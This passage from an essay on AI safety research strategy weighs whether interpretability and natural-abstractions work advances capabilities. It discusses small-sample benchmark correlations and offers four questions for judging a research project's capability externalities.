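One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations aren't causal and might not hold for later models, but still considered them a practical starting point for deciding which problems will persist as models grow. The author thought the correlations make most sense among models trained in similar ways.

A small sample can also mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied four benchmarks for AI agents. One score, which measures how often a model correctly recognizes harmless behavior, correlated at 0.85 with general knowledge among the first nine models they tested, but at only 0.16 among 20. Two safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, suggesting a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18. When they drew seven of those 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive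 or negative. The five-model example above would therefore be far too small for a real test.

A funder could not judge a particular project's effect on capabilities from the correlation alone, even if it were perfect. The correlation describes a benchmark across many models, but a project can affect capabilities through a paper, a tool or an idea that no safety benchmark measures.

### Research on values and research on everything

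One proposal for avoiding externalities is to study only the parts of a model that matter for safety. In the 2023 discussion of H3, an alignment researcher contrasted Anthropic's broad study of transformers, which had inspired new architectures, with a smaller project on how models represent values, which had produced a method for steering models.

The researcher reasoned that open-ended study turns up whatever is easiest to find. Improving capabilities is easier than alignment and many more people work on it, so capabilities researchers will use most of the findings. If researchers studied only values, their results would mainly help change values, and they could publish only the parts relevant to the safety question. On this view, a general solution to the mixing of concepts in neurons might do more harm than good, because everyone who builds models could use it.

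Others in the discussion thought it unfair to judge open-ended research by whether it had already solved a specific problem. Its supporters hope to understand models well enough to deal with dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which a project aimed at known dangers can't do. One participant also questioned whether capabilities will benefit more just because they are easier. If engineers already have many ways to improve a model, one more may add little, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be very valuable.

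Open-ended studies can also lead to safety tools, and the steering example offers some evidence of this. Another group developed a similar steering method at about the same time. One participant recalled that this group had drawn on an earlier study, unrelated to values, of a network trained to play the board game Othello.

The choice of target also matters more than the argument implies. Goodfire's team targeted a specific problem, hallucinations, but reducing them makes a model more useful to almost every customer. Work on power-seeking, or on models hiding their intentions from developers, would probably contribute less to capabilities, because removing those traits wouldn't make a model better at most tasks. But steering is a general technique, so anyone who can describe a concept with examples can use it for other purposes.

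The argument seems right about the average project, because fewer people can use a finding about one model's values than a finding about attention. But a safety program with only targeted projects would be poorly prepared for an unexpected problem. Nanda's two-week limit on open-ended exploration is one way to combine exploration with targeted projects.

### Questions to ask about a project

The historical cases suggest four questions that apply before anyone has a benchmark score.

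1. **Could the research reveal a fault in a whole class of models?** Zeiler and Fergus found a fault in the first layers of AlexNet, and studies of attention sinks explained a weakness of softmax. Everyone who uses the same design can fix such a fault. The sentiment neuron was a fact about one network, and nobody built a copy of it into GPT-1.
2. **Could it give designers a test?** Designers of H3, Hyena and Mamba could try out a new layer on small recall tasks before paying to train a large model. A test can influence many designs, including some by people who never read the original research.
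3. **Could it make models cheaper to run?** Several companies quickly adopted StreamingLLM because it saved computation.
4. **Who could use it first?** A company with its own large models can try an architectural idea immediately. A safety researcher may need several more discoveries before the same idea is of any use.

An agenda's contribution to capabilities matters less if other people would soon have found the same thing. It also has to be weighed against the expected safety benefit, because a project can avoid advancing capabilities simply by achieving nothing.

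Natural abstractions is a useful agenda to try these questions on because it has not yet visibly affected capabilities. Wentworth describes two approaches. One is to study physical systems, such as the gas, to find which summaries suit them. The other is to train several kinds of network on real-world data and look for regularities in how they represent it.

Comparing neural networks could reveal a fault in a class of models, which studying gases can't do directly. If researchers knew which quantities a system's future depends on, they might discover that one architecture consistently fails to represent some of them, much as early state space models were found to be bad at recall. Wentworth calls this half of the work wide open, so such a finding is possible but doesn't seem close.

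*A test for designers.* The theory is better suited to providing a test for designers, because it can identify in advance what a model ought to remember. A designer could show a model the motion of a hundred simulated molecules and later check whether its memory still contains their total energy. But designers took up the recall tasks because they had reason to think that recall matters for language. Nobody has shown that remembering the energy of a gas predicts how well a model handles language, so few designers have a reason to use such a test yet.

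A large externality could come from making models more efficient. Wentworth and Lorell describe a natural latent as the smallest variable that accounts for all the information two parts of the world carry about each other. In a long document, the corresponding variable would be the least information a model must keep from the first half to predict the second. A state space model has a fixed-size memory, so a practical way to compute that variable could make it much more efficient.

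The theory is far from providing such a method, however. Wentworth says it explains much more about what information matters than about how to represent it. His list of unsolved problems also includes how to fill in a system's details efficiently from its summary. Ordinary training already pushes networks to keep useful information and discard the rest, so an explicit method might improve on it only slightly.

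If the theory succeeds only in part, capabilities are likely to benefit first. The research is public, and a company could use a single intermediate result, such as a better way to compress a model's memory. For the safety plan to work, researchers would have to finish the theory, build reliable interpretability tools, find a suitable goal among a model's concepts and work out how to redirect the model toward it.

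These answers suggest that the externality is low now, mainly because the theory is so far from practical use, and would rise if the theory matures. The study of gases and other physical systems could continue in public with little risk. A result about trained networks would be a reason to reconsider, especially if it identified information that a popular architecture loses. Wentworth's group could then follow Hobbhahn and Chan's advice and show the result to a few trusted people first.
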